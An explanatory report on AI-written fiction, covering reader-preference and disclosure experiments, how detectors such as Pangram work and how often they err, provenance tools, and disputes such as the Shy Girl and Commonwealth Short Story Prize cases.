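Reputation also matters more in trade publishing. Hart publishes under 21 pen names, so if readers turn against one she can carry on with the others. A trade novelist usually has one name and needs readers to follow it from book to book. One theory in the Guardian article is that publishing houses avoid working with AI writers for fear of alienating a handful of top novelists, who almost all oppose AI. The literary agent Tess Callero wonders whether the big publishers have refused to promise never to release machine-made books because they hope to make money from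 them one day. Both may be true, since star novelists can deter publishers only while they bring in more money than AI books would.

There is still a temptation for individual authors to use AI, because a trade deal can pay far more for one manuscript than Hart earns from dozens. An author who expects nobody to find out has little reason to think about the publisher's reputation.

The two markets overlap, because publishers look for new authors in Amazon's charts, as Hachette did with Ballard. Readers spent $1.7 million on eight titles under the highest-earning byline among the AI books in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study. That looks much more like a successful trade career than like Hart's business, and a publisher that saw only the sales figures would have good reason to make an offer.

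## Whether readers want AI-written books

The sales figures from Amazon show that people buy AI-written novels, but not that they want them. None of the 14,419 novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues scanned disclosed whether it contained AI text, so buyers could only guess. Experimenters can separate readers' opinions of the text from their reactions to its author. They can hide who wrote each passage and ask people which one they prefer, or keep the passage the same and change what people believe about its author. Readers often choose the AI's text when they don't know its origin, but tend to like it less when told that an AI wrote it.

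### Trained writers against models

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a blind contest between human writers and AI models. The researchers hired 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes, and paid them $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words. Each excerpt had to imitate one of 50 acclaimed authors, among them Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. The writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the excerpt, and could take as long as they liked. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) did the same task from the same instructions.

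Judges then read a human excerpt and an AI excerpt side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the famous author's own passage and chose the closer imitation. The expert judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The lay judges were 516 college-educated people in Britain and the United States.

The researchers tested the models in two ways, prompting and fine-tuning. A prompted model works only from the instructions and examples it is given, while fine-tuning changes the model itself through further training. For the fine-tuning, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors, split them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage. They then trained a separate version of GPT-4o for each author to reconstruct the original passages from these descriptions.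 They excluded the passages on which the contest was based, so each model had to apply its author's writing habits to new material.

| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, better writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| Experts, closer imitation | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Lay readers, better writing | 1.82 | 5.42 |
| Lay readers, closer imitation | 1.06 | 16.65 |

These figures are odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that judges preferred the AI excerpts, and one below 1 means that they preferred the human ones, but 1.06 is too close to 1 to count as a preference. If judges pick the AI excerpt with probability p, the odds of picking it are p/(1 − p) and the odds of picking the human one are (1 − p)/p. Dividing the first by the second gives p²/(1 − p)², and the squaring makes the preferences look stronger than they were. Lay readers picked the fine-tuned model's excerpt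 about 70 percent of the time (an odds ratio of 5.42), and experts picked it about 58 percent of the time (1.87).

The experts preferred the AI's prose only after fine-tuning, while the lay readers had preferred it from the start. Clichés explain a little of the experts' shift. With prompted models, clichés accounted for about 16 percent of the link between how machine-like an excerpt was and how much the experts disliked it. After fine-tuning, they accounted for roughly 1 percent.

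*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examines the reasons the judges gave in what is evidently the same contest with fewer lay judges. Lay readers mostly praised excerpts for being smooth, clear or easy to follow, while experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. Someone choosing a thriller for a flight probably has more in common with the lay readers, so critics' contempt for AI prose may not be enough to make it fail.

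The lay readers preferred AI writing on average, but they hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 on writing quality with prompted models and 0.12 with fine-tuned ones. Because their tastes differed so much, a publisher could still sell human prose to many of them.

The contest may also have favored the AI models. Novelists rarely write 450-word imitations of Han Kang, and one who does it badly might be very good in her own voice. A short excerpt also can't show whether a plot works over a whole book. The researchers acknowledge that the models of the time couldn't sustain a long narrative by themselves, though they thought later models would. They also cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared short passages and 54 percent preferred the AI's. That preference is slight,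 but it doesn't suggest that readers immediately dislike AI prose.

### Longer texts and newer models

Two tests from 2026 favour human writers. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), avid fiction readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts from novels in French, Polish and Japanese. Each excerpt was about 25 to 30 pages, long enough for small faults to become annoying. The readers found the AI translations acceptable but preferred the human ones. Supposed signs of AI, such as dashes, misled them, as did the belief that AI doesn't swear, so they can't have preferred the human translations simply because they recognised the AI ones and marked them down.

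A translation test leaves out much of a novelist's work, because a person had already invented the plot and characters. But it does isolate the prose, and its result on that conflicts with the 2025 contest's. One possible reason is length. Another is that the human translators were doing their normal job, while the MFA writers were imitating other authors.

*Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write scripts with a library of writing skills derived from twenty novels. Five readers each compared 15 pairs of scripts. They chose the human script 47 times and the AI script 21 times, and called seven ties. They noted that the human scripts were sometimes more emotionally intense at key moments. The model did worse with an empty library. The sample of readers was very small, and two of them had helped write the paper, though any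 resulting bias should have favored the AI scripts.

Neither test used whole original novels. Amazon sales come closer to showing what readers want, since customers choose complete books and pay for them. AI novels make up a smaller share of sales there than of titles, but some sell very well. Chakrabarty and colleagues' market study offers a clue to what their buyers like. It measured how much of the text consists of rare phrases, defined as five or more words that appear together in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the internet. Such phrases cover 41.6 percent of the text in the best-selling AI novels, 37.2 percent in self-published bestsellers with no AI text, and 19.1 percent in books that won or were nominated for major literary prizes.

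By this measure, Amazon's human bestsellers resemble its AI bestsellers far more than they resemble prize-winning fiction. Among the AI bestsellers, those with more of these phrases tended to earn more. The overlap suggests that the readers most exposed to AI novels were already buying books written in fairly familiar language, as Read would expect. It doesn't measure quality or prove that anyone copied a particular book.

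### What a label changes

Telling people that an AI wrote a passage usually lowers their opinion of it, though not by much. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments in which Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans asked 27,491 participants to rate creative writing, and varied whether participants believed that an AI model had produced it. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2 percent, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school. They also fell when participants believed that a person had written the text with an AI's help. Ratings seem to drop because people see the writing as less authentic.

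That result is stronger than the researchers' earlier one. In *Art-ificial Intelligence*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) found no meaningful effect on short stories, only on emotional first-person poems. An effect of a few percent is easy to miss in a small experiment, which may explain the difference. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) also found that disclosure lowered ratings of both essays and stories, especially when the AI had supplied content. Disclosure also often made readers disagree more about the same text.

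The main result on the other side comes from *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), which used two summer stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each participant saw one story, credited to J. Taylor, "an American short fiction writer", to Claude, or to no one. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with none, but none of these differences was statistically reliable.

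The drop from 4.72 to 4.52 is about 4 percent, close to the 6.2 percent in the much larger study. An experiment with 254 people can't reliably detect an effect of that size, as Todasco and Cesare acknowledge, so the result doesn't show that the penalty has disappeared. Both sides have trouble explaining the low score for the story with no stated author, since those readers had no author to object to.

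The study's clearest finding concerns effort. Participants guessed that J. Taylor had spent about two and a half hours on the story and that Claude had spent six minutes. Those who thought more work had gone into the story enjoyed it more, even if they knew that Claude had written it. People who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when it was credited to Claude, while enthusiasts recommended it about as readily either way. The average effect can therefore be small even when some readers object strongly.

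Ratings are also a poor guide to whether anyone would buy the book. A 6.2 percent drop would take *Shy Girl*'s average on Goodreads from 3.51 stars to about 3.3, which wouldn't stop a horror novel from selling. But researchers pay participants to read whatever appears on the screen, so someone who would never buy an AI-written novel still reads the page and gives it a five instead of a six.

Most books carry no label about AI, so readers make their own assumptions about who wrote them. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of visual art, found that people who love an AI-made picture tend to think a human made it. If the same is true of novels, the preference for human work may even help a well-made AI book, because readers who enjoy it will assume a person wrote it.

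### The readers of *Shy Girl*

That seems to have happened to Rachel Meghan, the self-described AI hater who praised *Shy Girl* twice before the Times questioned its authorship. In May she wrote for Poynter, a journalism institute, about her five-star review, and The Human2AI summarises her account. She points to how critics work, with many review copies and little time for each, and doesn't take her mistake as proof that nobody can recognise AI writing.

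The reviewer may have missed the signs of a chatbot because she read in haste, but that doesn't explain why she liked the book. Most people read horror novels at least as quickly as critics do, and they aren't looking for those signs either. Her review is good evidence that the text could please an experienced reader who believed a woman had written it, though it can't show how many readers felt the same.

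The Washington Times (2026) reports that the novel at first received positive reviews and thousands of Goodreads ratings, before many readers began to object. These early readers were mostly fans of violent horror who had chosen the book themselves, so they were easier to please than a random sample of readers would have been. However, they were also the people a publisher would have been selling the book to.

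Other readers found the book poor. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) quotes the magazine's own reviewer, who called it "lackluster" and complained that it "doesn't have much new to say". The reviewer thought the plot read like a simplified blend of Emma Donoghue's *Room* and Rachel Yoder's *Nightbitch*. A critic could say the same of many debuts written by people. A one-star reviewer quoted in Miller's Book Review's *Use AI, Lose Your Book Deal* began with "Really bad" before adding that AI probably wrote the book.

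In the labelling experiments, people learn a text's origin and then lower their opinion of it, but many of *Shy Girl*'s accusers seem to have disliked the sentences first and then looked for a cause. chandlerks, in *Dog Eat Dog*, admires the frankie's shelf video because the reviewer examines the novel's word choices and constructions at length before asking what it would mean if Ballard had used AI. borywrites, in *Don't Sleep on Readers*, credits ordinary readers on Goodreads, Reddit and Amazon with getting the book cancelled, though Hachette acted only after the Times called.

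Some readers liked the novel, while others recognized it as AI-written. Lincoln Michel, a novelist who writes the newsletter Counter Craft, accepts this more readily than most opponents of AI writing. He thought the parts he read were bad, but he gives "a point to the AI boosters" because some people clearly bought the book and enjoyed it. He concludes that "LLM slop has achieved human slop levels".

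This concession is limited, because publishers have always been able to sell mediocre horror and Michel doesn't think AI can compete with good authors. But it does rule out the hope that nobody will want AI-written books once they reach the shops.

### Liking the book and minding who wrote it

A reader could consistently enjoy *Shy Girl* and then feel cheated, because she may want both a gripping story and a person behind it. The MFA writers had a similar experience when they learned they had picked a machine's work. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them. Some began to question their idea of good writing, and many no longer trusted themselves to tell good AI prose from a person's. They also began to value writing more for the process and intention behind it and less for how it reads.

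A sceptic would say the writers had changed their standard after the fact. Anyone who agrees with Shriver that a good enough machine novel shouldn't put readers off will trust the blind tests. The UnHerd essayist, who compares undisclosed AI writing to forgery, would reply that the writers had always cared who wrote the text. On that view the labelled tests are the fair ones, because blind tests hide something readers care about. No experiment can settle which preference is the real one, but either can affect sales, depending on what buyers know when they pay.

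Read already suspected that people like AI work until they learn that AI made it, so he has little reason to expect a lack of demand to stop AI-written books as long as their authors don't disclose the AI use. Marche remarked that nobody minded the AI in *Shy Girl* until someone pointed it out. That is true of Meghan, but other people disliked the prose from the start.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon suggest that courts might excuse some AI training on copyrighted books if the resulting text prominently disclosed its origin, on the assumption that informed readers would be less inclined to buy it. They acknowledge that they didn't test this assumption and that a low price might keep people buying anyway. With fine-tuning, raw text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author, while their MFA writers would have earned $25,000 for a manuscript of the same length. The $81 excludes the human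 work needed to turn that text into a publishable book.

Michel expects some readers to refuse AI in the art they consume, some not to care, and a fair number to seek it out. He suspects that most of the enthusiasts will pay for better models and prompt their own stories instead of buying a book that someone else prompted. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) offers some support for this. In a collection of more than 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT, over a third involved generating fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. Heavy users dominated, so this doesn't mean that a third of people want AI stories. But it suggests that the keenest readers of AI fiction already generate their own, and that trade publishers would do better to serve the readers who refuse it.

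Readers who object to AI-written books can avoid only the ones they recognise, so a strong preference for human writing can have almost no effect on sales. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people would buy a novel if they thought a person wrote it, but 600 of them would reject it if they knew an AI did. If only 50 typical buyers among the 1,000 find out before paying, the novel loses about 30 sales. If a label on the cover tells everyone, it loses 600.

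Reader reviews don't close that gap very well. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, nearly all nonfiction, and found that 4.4 percent of the reviews raised the suspicion of AI authorship. Half of the critical reviews collected for *The ChatGPT Millionaire* raised it, yet the book averaged 4.1 stars across 4,603 reviews. Books under suspicion ranked no worse on their bestseller lists than the others, partly because a sample of bestsellers would leave out any book whose sales had been badly hurt by suspicion.

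Reviewers' accusations were also unreliable. Two of the accused books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so reviewers can use "AI-generated" just to mean dull. Some of these reviews correctly warn buyers about AI-written books, but buyers who believed all of them would also avoid some books written by people.

*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading general-purpose models now recognise AI prose about as well as specialised detectors do, so a suspicious buyer could also show a chatbot the free sample. Few people will bother for a cheap romance, and the check may not work on the books they would like most. In the 2025 contest, Pangram flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones, which both groups of judges preferred to the human writers' work.

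## Whether AI-written books can be detected

Since *Shy Girl*, readers and publishers trying to identify AI-written books have relied mostly on Pangram, a detection program. In tests so far, it has very rarely mistaken human prose for AI writing. It is less clear what its scores mean for a whole novel, or whether it will still work in a few years.

### How a trained detector works

Pangram's developers train the program on human writing, pairing each piece with a counterpart written by an LLM. The Atlantic's *America Has a Pangram Problem* gives the example of a magazine's book review paired with an AI review of the same book. Because both pieces have the same subject and form, the program has to learn differences in wording. Leslie writes that Pangram uses millions of human texts, each with its "synthetic mirror". The developers then look for texts the program misclassifies, generate more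 AI text resembling them, and retrain it until the errors stop. Pangram says it also starts training on new LLMs as soon as companies release them.

The detector GPTZero instead measures how surprising a text's word choices are and how much that surprise varies, according to the research group Epoch AI. Some early detectors were very inaccurate. The Atlantic reports that in 2023 a program called ZeroGPT labeled the US Constitution AI-written, and that OpenAI abandoned its own detector because of its low accuracy. Much of the public's distrust of detectors probably dates from then.

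A detector gives each passage a score, s, and labels the passage AI-generated if s reaches a threshold, τ. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, define the two kinds of error as follows:

- False positive rate = Pr(s ≥ τ | a human wrote the passage)
- False negative rate = Pr(s < τ | an AI wrote the passage)

Raising a detector's threshold for labeling text as AI-written reduces the amount of human writing it wrongly flags but lets more AI text through. When Jabarian and Imas raised Pangram's threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, its false positive rate fell from 0.1 percent to zero, while the share of Claude Opus 4 passages it missed rose from 1.2 to 2.2 percent.

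### What "78 percent" means for a novel

Pangram divides a long text into segments and labels each one. In one large scan of old books, described below, the segments averaged 359 words. At that length, a 90,000-word novel would have about 250 segments, and a score of 78 percent would mean the program had flagged about 195 of them. The remaining 22 percent may still include AI text, because Pangram misses AI text more often than it wrongly flags human text.

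Freddie deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, complains that many people read "100% AI" as "100% confidence", although the figure is the share of the text judged to be AI-written. He also finds it suspicious that so many results are exactly 0 or 100 percent, when a lot of published AI writing must mix human and AI text. The second complaint is weaker for short texts. A 700-word article may have only two segments, and if a human wrote both or an AI wrote both, a good detector should give an extreme result. A novel has many more segments, so a mixed result is easier to get.

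The total also doesn't show where the flagged text is. In *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, the publishing expert Jane Friedman (2026) explains that Pangram might label the first seven paragraphs of a chapter human, the next 18 AI-written and the last one human again. An editor could learn more from that pattern than from the percentage. If the flagged text fills whole chapters, someone probably generated them with AI, whereas scattered paragraphs suggest that someone used AI to patch a draft.

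How much editing counts as AI use also matters. Some of the test collections in *Frontier models need only one text* treat a human draft as AI prose if a chatbot has edited it at all, even though the lightest edits changed a median of 2 percent of the words. Pangram labels text "AI-assisted" only above a certain level of editing. A few corrected commas shouldn't affect Pangram's score much, but a chatbot's thorough rewrite of a human draft could produce a very high score.

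Scores from different detectors aren't interchangeable. Entangled Text's *A 72.5% AI score for Jørn Lier Horst's bestseller* (2026), on the news page of a company that sells AI writing software, covers a Norwegian dispute over a detector called Skrivera. Horst says he used ChatGPT only for research and line edits, and that Skrivera gave a 72 percent AI score to the op-ed he wrote in his own defence. If he wrote the op-ed unaided, that score is a serious error, but Pangram's test results don't measure how often Skrivera makes such errors.

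### What readers notice

Readers usually try to identify AI writing by its style. Leslie lists metaphors that make no sense, sentences built on "not x, but y", and overuse of words such as "hums" and "quiet". To Vima's *Writers Are Going to Extremes to Prove They Didn’t Use AI* adds excessive polish, lists of three and punchy line breaks. Chatbots learned all of these habits from human writing. A detector also looks for patterns in wording, but it weighs many of them together, and researchers can measure how often it is wrong.

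Some people are very good at detecting AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired annotators to judge 300 non-fiction articles and explain their decisions. The majority vote of five frequent users of LLMs was wrong about only one article, which beat most of the detectors in the study. They relied heavily on particular words but also noticed subtler features that are hard for software to assess. Their success supports Leslie's advice that literary people should read more chatbot prose. It doesn't support trusting a lone Goodreads reviewer's verdict on a novel, because the result came from five experienced people voting on articles.

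The signs people use to spot AI writing also go out of date. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) note in *StoryScope* that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 uses far fewer dashes than earlier models did, so they tested whether plot and structure alone could reveal AI authorship. They took 10,272 human short stories, worked out a writing prompt for each, and had five LLMs write stories averaging nearly 5,000 words from the same prompts. The AI stories tended to spell out their themes and follow a single tidy plot, while the human ones had more flashbacks and morally ambiguous choices.

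A classifier that used only plot features scored 93.2 on a scale where 100 means it never mistakes AI stories for human ones or the reverse. The score hardly changed when the researchers edited the AI stories to alter their style. Classifiers that used wording scored up to 99.9, so plot is mainly useful as a backup if wording stops being reliable. A score of 93 would be much too low to justify accusing anyone of using AI.

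### Independent tests

The University of Chicago study by Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including 1,000 excerpts from novels, and had four LLMs write matching ones. Epoch AI ran a smaller test on the detectors' June 2026 versions, with passages of about 500 words. Its human fiction was by published authors and predated 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI fiction, first by imitating a particular author and then from a simple prompt on the same topic.

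| Fiction only | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text wrongly flagged, 2025 | 0% | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| AI text missed, 2025 (range across models) | 0% | 0–3.2% | 0–0.6% |
| Human text wrongly flagged, 2026 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| AI text missed, 2026, simple prompt | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| AI text missed, 2026, imitating an author | 1% | 2% | 5% |

The two tests found very different false positive rates for Originality. Jabarian and Imas took their novels from Project Gutenberg, an archive of mostly old books, and set each detector's threshold to whatever worked best on those same passages. Epoch AI used newer fiction and the detectors' default settings, which is closer to what an editor would do. McIlroy said that GPTZero and Originality had both confirmed Pangram's finding on *Shy Girl*, but Originality flags a tenth of human fiction, so its agreement is weaker evidence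 than GPTZero's.

*Frontier models need only one text*, from November, is the largest test of current models. One of its authors is from Pangram, and the newest version of Pangram's detector wrongly flagged none of the 9,687 human documents and caught 97 percent of the fully AI-generated ones. The collection includes fiction, essays, news and peer reviews. Many of the texts were public, so detectors might have been trained on them. The researchers also tested 200 newer stories, and accuracy was at most 3.4 percent lower than on the other fiction.

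As a rule of thumb, a detector that makes no mistakes on n independent texts could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n. That is 1.8 percent for Epoch AI's 165 passages of human fiction and about 1 in 3,200 for the 9,687 documents. Pangram advertises a rate of 1 in 10,000, based on its own testing of tens of millions of documents, and The Week's *Pangram* (2026) gives a newer figure of 1 in 24,000. The independent tests are consistent with these rates but are too small to confirm them.

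Pangram might pass such tests only because it has memorised old books. *Scanning for Pangram errors* (VeryFinePrint, 2026), by the moderator of a romance community, checked this using scans of 45 old books that seemed to have no digital edition. The scans gave 2.9 million words in 8,029 segments, of which Pangram flagged four as AI-written. In all four, the software that turned the page images into text had invented a table on a blank page, so Pangram was correct to flag them.

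*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays submitted before ChatGPT and found very few false positives when only the label "AI" counted, but many more when "mixed" counted too. An estimate of how much of a book is AI-written will therefore be less reliable if it includes passages labeled "mixed".

Researchers also don't know whether detectors make more mistakes on writing by people who now read chatbot prose all day, and this gap is harder to close. They measure false positives on old writing because they can be sure that no chatbot wrote it, but they can't be nearly as sure about a manuscript from 2026. Alex Kirshner, a Slate writer quoted in The Week, fears that he has begun to absorb the way a chatbot thinks. He runs his work through Pangram before publication and has rewritten his own sentences so that it wouldn't flag them.

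### Ten thousand manuscripts

VeryFinePrint writes that if Pangram calls a text AI, there is only a one in 10,000 chance that a human wrote it. This makes the common mistake of confusing the false positive rate, which is the chance that a human text gets flagged, with the chance that a flagged text is human. The latter also depends on what share of the texts tested are AI-written.

Suppose that publishers receive 10,000 manuscripts and that a share a of them are AI-generated. The detector wrongly flags a share f of the human manuscripts and misses a share m of the AI ones. Then:

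- Honest authors accused = 10,000 × (1 − a) × f
- Share of accusations that are wrong = (1 − a)f / [(1 − a)f + a(1 − m)]

A reasonable first guess for a is 20 percent, because Chakrabarty and colleagues found substantial AI text in that share of self-published novels. The share may be different for submissions to a publisher, so the table also includes 1 percent. The table uses a miss rate of 3 percent for AI manuscripts, which was Pangram's rate in the November test.

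| False positive rate | Honest authors accused (20% AI) | Accusations that are wrong (20% AI) | Honest authors accused (1% AI) | Accusations that are wrong (1% AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Pangram's claim) | 1 | 0.04% | 1 | 1% |
| 1 in 200 (advertised by Turnitin, a detector for schools) | 40 | 2% | 50 | 34% |
| 16 in 165 (Originality on fiction, Epoch AI) | 776 | 29% | 960 | 91% |

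If Pangram's claim is right, a publisher could screen every submission and falsely accuse about one author. With a detector as error-prone as the one in the bottom row, most accusations would be false if few authors cheated. Pangram made this argument against its rival Originality in the *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), which put Originality's false positive rate at 9.24 percent.

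The calculation treats each manuscript as a single test, but a novel has hundreds of segments. If Pangram wrongly flags one human segment in 10,000, the chance of at least one false flag in a 250-segment novel is 1 − 0.9999²⁵⁰, or about 2.5 percent. A publisher that took any flagged segment as proof would accuse about 200 of the 8,000 honest authors instead of one.

The same novel would need 63 flagged segments to exceed 25 percent, and random errors would almost never produce that many. Consistent errors might, because a style that confuses the detector on page 10 may well confuse it on page 200. VeryFinePrint's scans suggest that such errors are uncommon, but a sample of 45 can't rule out that they affect several percent of books.

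Andrea Bartz's next novel, *Delete Your Account*, is about generative AI and includes chatbot conversations and marketing copy that she wrote in imitation of an LLM. According to 凤凰网, she is afraid that a detector will flag them. If one did, the flags should cluster in the imitations, and the reason would be clear to anyone who looked at the pages but not to someone who saw only a percentage on social media.

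Even a detector with a low error rate can wrongly flag many writers. Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, told Wired that the guild had heard of several people whose own writing was identified as AI. At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a million scans of human-written work would produce 100 false flags. The Atlantic suggests that a mostly reliable detector may in some ways be more dangerous than a broken one, presumably because people are more likely to believe it. A Simon & Schuster spokesperson said in a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima that the publisher won't draw conclusions about authors from such tools because they produce false positives. That risk is a good reason not to cancel a book based on a score alone, but a weak reason not to investigate a high score.

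### The Commonwealth Prize winners

After readers accused one of the 2026 winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, Pangram ran its detector on every winning story since 2012. Leslie reports that it labelled them all human except one from 2025 and three from 2026. With five regional winners a year, about 55 of the stories predate ChatGPT, and the detector flagged none of those.

This is better evidence than a score for one story, because it shows that Pangram doesn't simply mistake solemn, metaphor-heavy prize fiction for AI writing. Even if it wrongly flagged one such story in every hundred, the chance of it wrongly flagging three out of five in a single year would be about 1 in 100,000. The timing is also consistent with AI use, since all the flagged stories come from years when chatbots could write a passable story.

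The check has weaknesses, however. Pangram chose to run it and benefits from the publicity. As a Reddit user objected, Pangram may also have trained its program on the old winners as examples of human writing, since they are easy to find online. VeryFinePrint's unscanned books make memorisation a less likely explanation, but they weren't prize stories. And if human writers are picking up habits from chatbots, several winners in the same year could have done so.

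The clean early years also bear on the charge that detectors are biased against writers from outside Britain and America, since the prize draws on the whole Commonwealth. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) describes a more direct check by the blogger Cremieux, in which Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the Pan African Review published before 2024. The sample is small and limited to non-fiction, and Whitcomb reports the result second-hand, but it counts against the idea that Pangram mistakes careful African English for a chatbot's.

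### Will detection last?

Researchers told The Guardian in March 2026 that publishers soon "won't stand a chance" of telling AI books from human ones. An essay in The Bookseller made the same forecast, citing Autonovel, an open-source program from the AI lab Nous Research. Autonovel produced *The Second Son of the House of Bells*, a 79,000-word novel in 19 chapters, with no human involvement after the start. It invented the world and characters, drafted and revised the chapters, typeset the book, and made a cover and an audiobook. It is also designed to remove the habits that make AI prose easy to spot. The essay concludes that *Shy Girl* belongs to a brief early period when AI writing can still be detected, and that publishers should make disclosure normal instead of relying on detection.

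Autonovel shows that a person is no longer needed to assemble a whole novel. It is weaker evidence about detection, because the essay doesn't report how a detector scored the book. Removing the habits that human readers recognize in AI writing may not remove the ones a trained detector uses.

The evidence so far favours the detectors. Models have improved enormously since 2023, but detectors that once flagged the Constitution as AI-written now catch nearly all unedited AI fiction. In Pangram's 2024 report, GPTZero missed 10 percent of AI text, whereas Epoch AI found in 2026 that it missed about 1 percent of text from simple prompts. General-purpose models have also become better at detection. In the November study, GPT-4o, from 2024, judged prose correctly only 55 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Checking is also becoming cheaper. At the prices in that study,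 scanning a 90,000-word novel would cost $45 with Pangram and roughly $3 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

But most of this evidence concerns text that nobody tried to disguise. AI text is harder to flag when it has been edited or rewritten, or when it comes from a fine-tuned model. In the 2025 contest between MFA writers and AI, an older version of Pangram caught hardly any of the fine-tuned models' excerpts. Friedman notes that Pangram errs on the side of missing AI text rather than accusing honest writers, and she wonders whether it can keep up with people who use AI in sophisticated ways. Jabarian and Imas expect an arms race and recommend regular public audits, like regulators' stress tests of banks.

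The forecast that detection will soon stop working may therefore prove right only for careful cheats. Someone who generates 200 novels a year has little time to disguise each one, but an author hoping for a large advance has good reason to spend months disguising a single manuscript.

Watermarks could help detect AI-written books when the writer makes little effort to hide the use of AI. A watermark is a pattern that an AI company builds into its model's output so that software can recognise it later. CJR reports that Claude now adds one to its text. A writer can avoid watermarks by choosing a model that doesn't add them.

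### Recording the writing process

Several companies now sell a different kind of evidence, a provenance record, which consists of drafts, notes, timestamps or logs that show how someone wrote a text. 凤凰网's account of the November Wired article names Workings, Blindproof, Wintertext, Human Ink and ObraVera, which between them log a writer's typing, save revision histories, and use timestamps and cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text, and it changes if anyone alters even a comma. Together with a reliable timestamp, it proves that this exact text existed at a certain time.

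A log of the writing process doesn't prove who thought of the words. Spero points out that someone can copy out a chatbot's text by hand, and the log will show a person typing. ObraVera's developer concedes that the tool can show who registered a passage and when, but not whether an AI produced it. Honest writers may also have patchy records, because they move between documents, redraft constantly and dictate ideas into their phones.

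Drafts and notes are also weak evidence that a person wrote a book without AI. Friedman argues that they can make AI more useful, since a writer who is stuck can give a chatbot her character notes and half a manuscript and ask it to fix the plot or finish the book. She would then have plenty of genuine notes for a partly AI-generated novel. One author recently showed her agent 11 drafts and still couldn't persuade her.

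Friedman's title slightly overstates the case, however, because drafts can answer narrower questions. A draft from before ChatGPT's release shows which sentences the author had already written. If an author blames an editor, a dated copy from before the edit would show whether the suspicious wording was already there, and someone could run both versions through a detector.

Friedman doubts that agents and publishers will widely accept certification that requires writers to spend money or time, partly because people could forge the evidence. Rasenberger objects to the burden on writers, and the Authors Guild opposes forcing them to use these tools. An honest novelist who wrote her book in notebooks and threw them away would have less evidence that she wrote it than a cheat who had kept the software running.

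## Whether publishers, prizes and the law can keep AI-written books out

Since *Shy Girl*, publishers, agents and prize organisers have had to judge more authors on this kind of evidence, and they have sometimes reached opposite decisions when the evidence was very similar. Their decisions are the best available test of whether the book trade can refuse AI-written work.

### The Commonwealth Prize keeps its winner

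In May 2026 the Commonwealth Short Story Prize named "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, as its Caribbean winner. The literary magazine Granta published the story online with the other regional winners. According to Pangram's *AI is writing prize winning fiction*, Nabeel Qureshi made his accusation on X two days after the announcement, and another user then obtained the 100 percent score from Pangram.

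The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, defended its writers. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, its director-general, Farook (2026), said the judges used no AI checkers because the entries are unpublished, and uploading them would raise problems of consent and ownership. Every shortlisted writer had stated that they used no AI. Farook said the prize "must operate on the principle of trust" until a reliable tool appeared.

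Granta's publisher, Rausing (2026), was less sure. The magazine had given the story to Claude, which described it as "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human" but flagged a few passages as too oddly specific for a model. She kept the story online while the Foundation investigated, and wrote that "perhaps we never will know". Kevin Jared Hosein, who won the Caribbean prize in 2015, was furious about both decisions, according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). He also claimed that AI had altered Nazir's author photo, though that has no bearing on who wrote the story.

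The Foundation finished its review on 22 June. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026), it said it had interviewed all the regional winners, examined their drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and was satisfied that none of them had used AI to write their stories. About a week later it made Nazir the overall winner. According to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, he said he had written six or seven drafts, often dictating into his phone and polishing each line before moving on. Granta ended its partnership of more than ten years with the prize.

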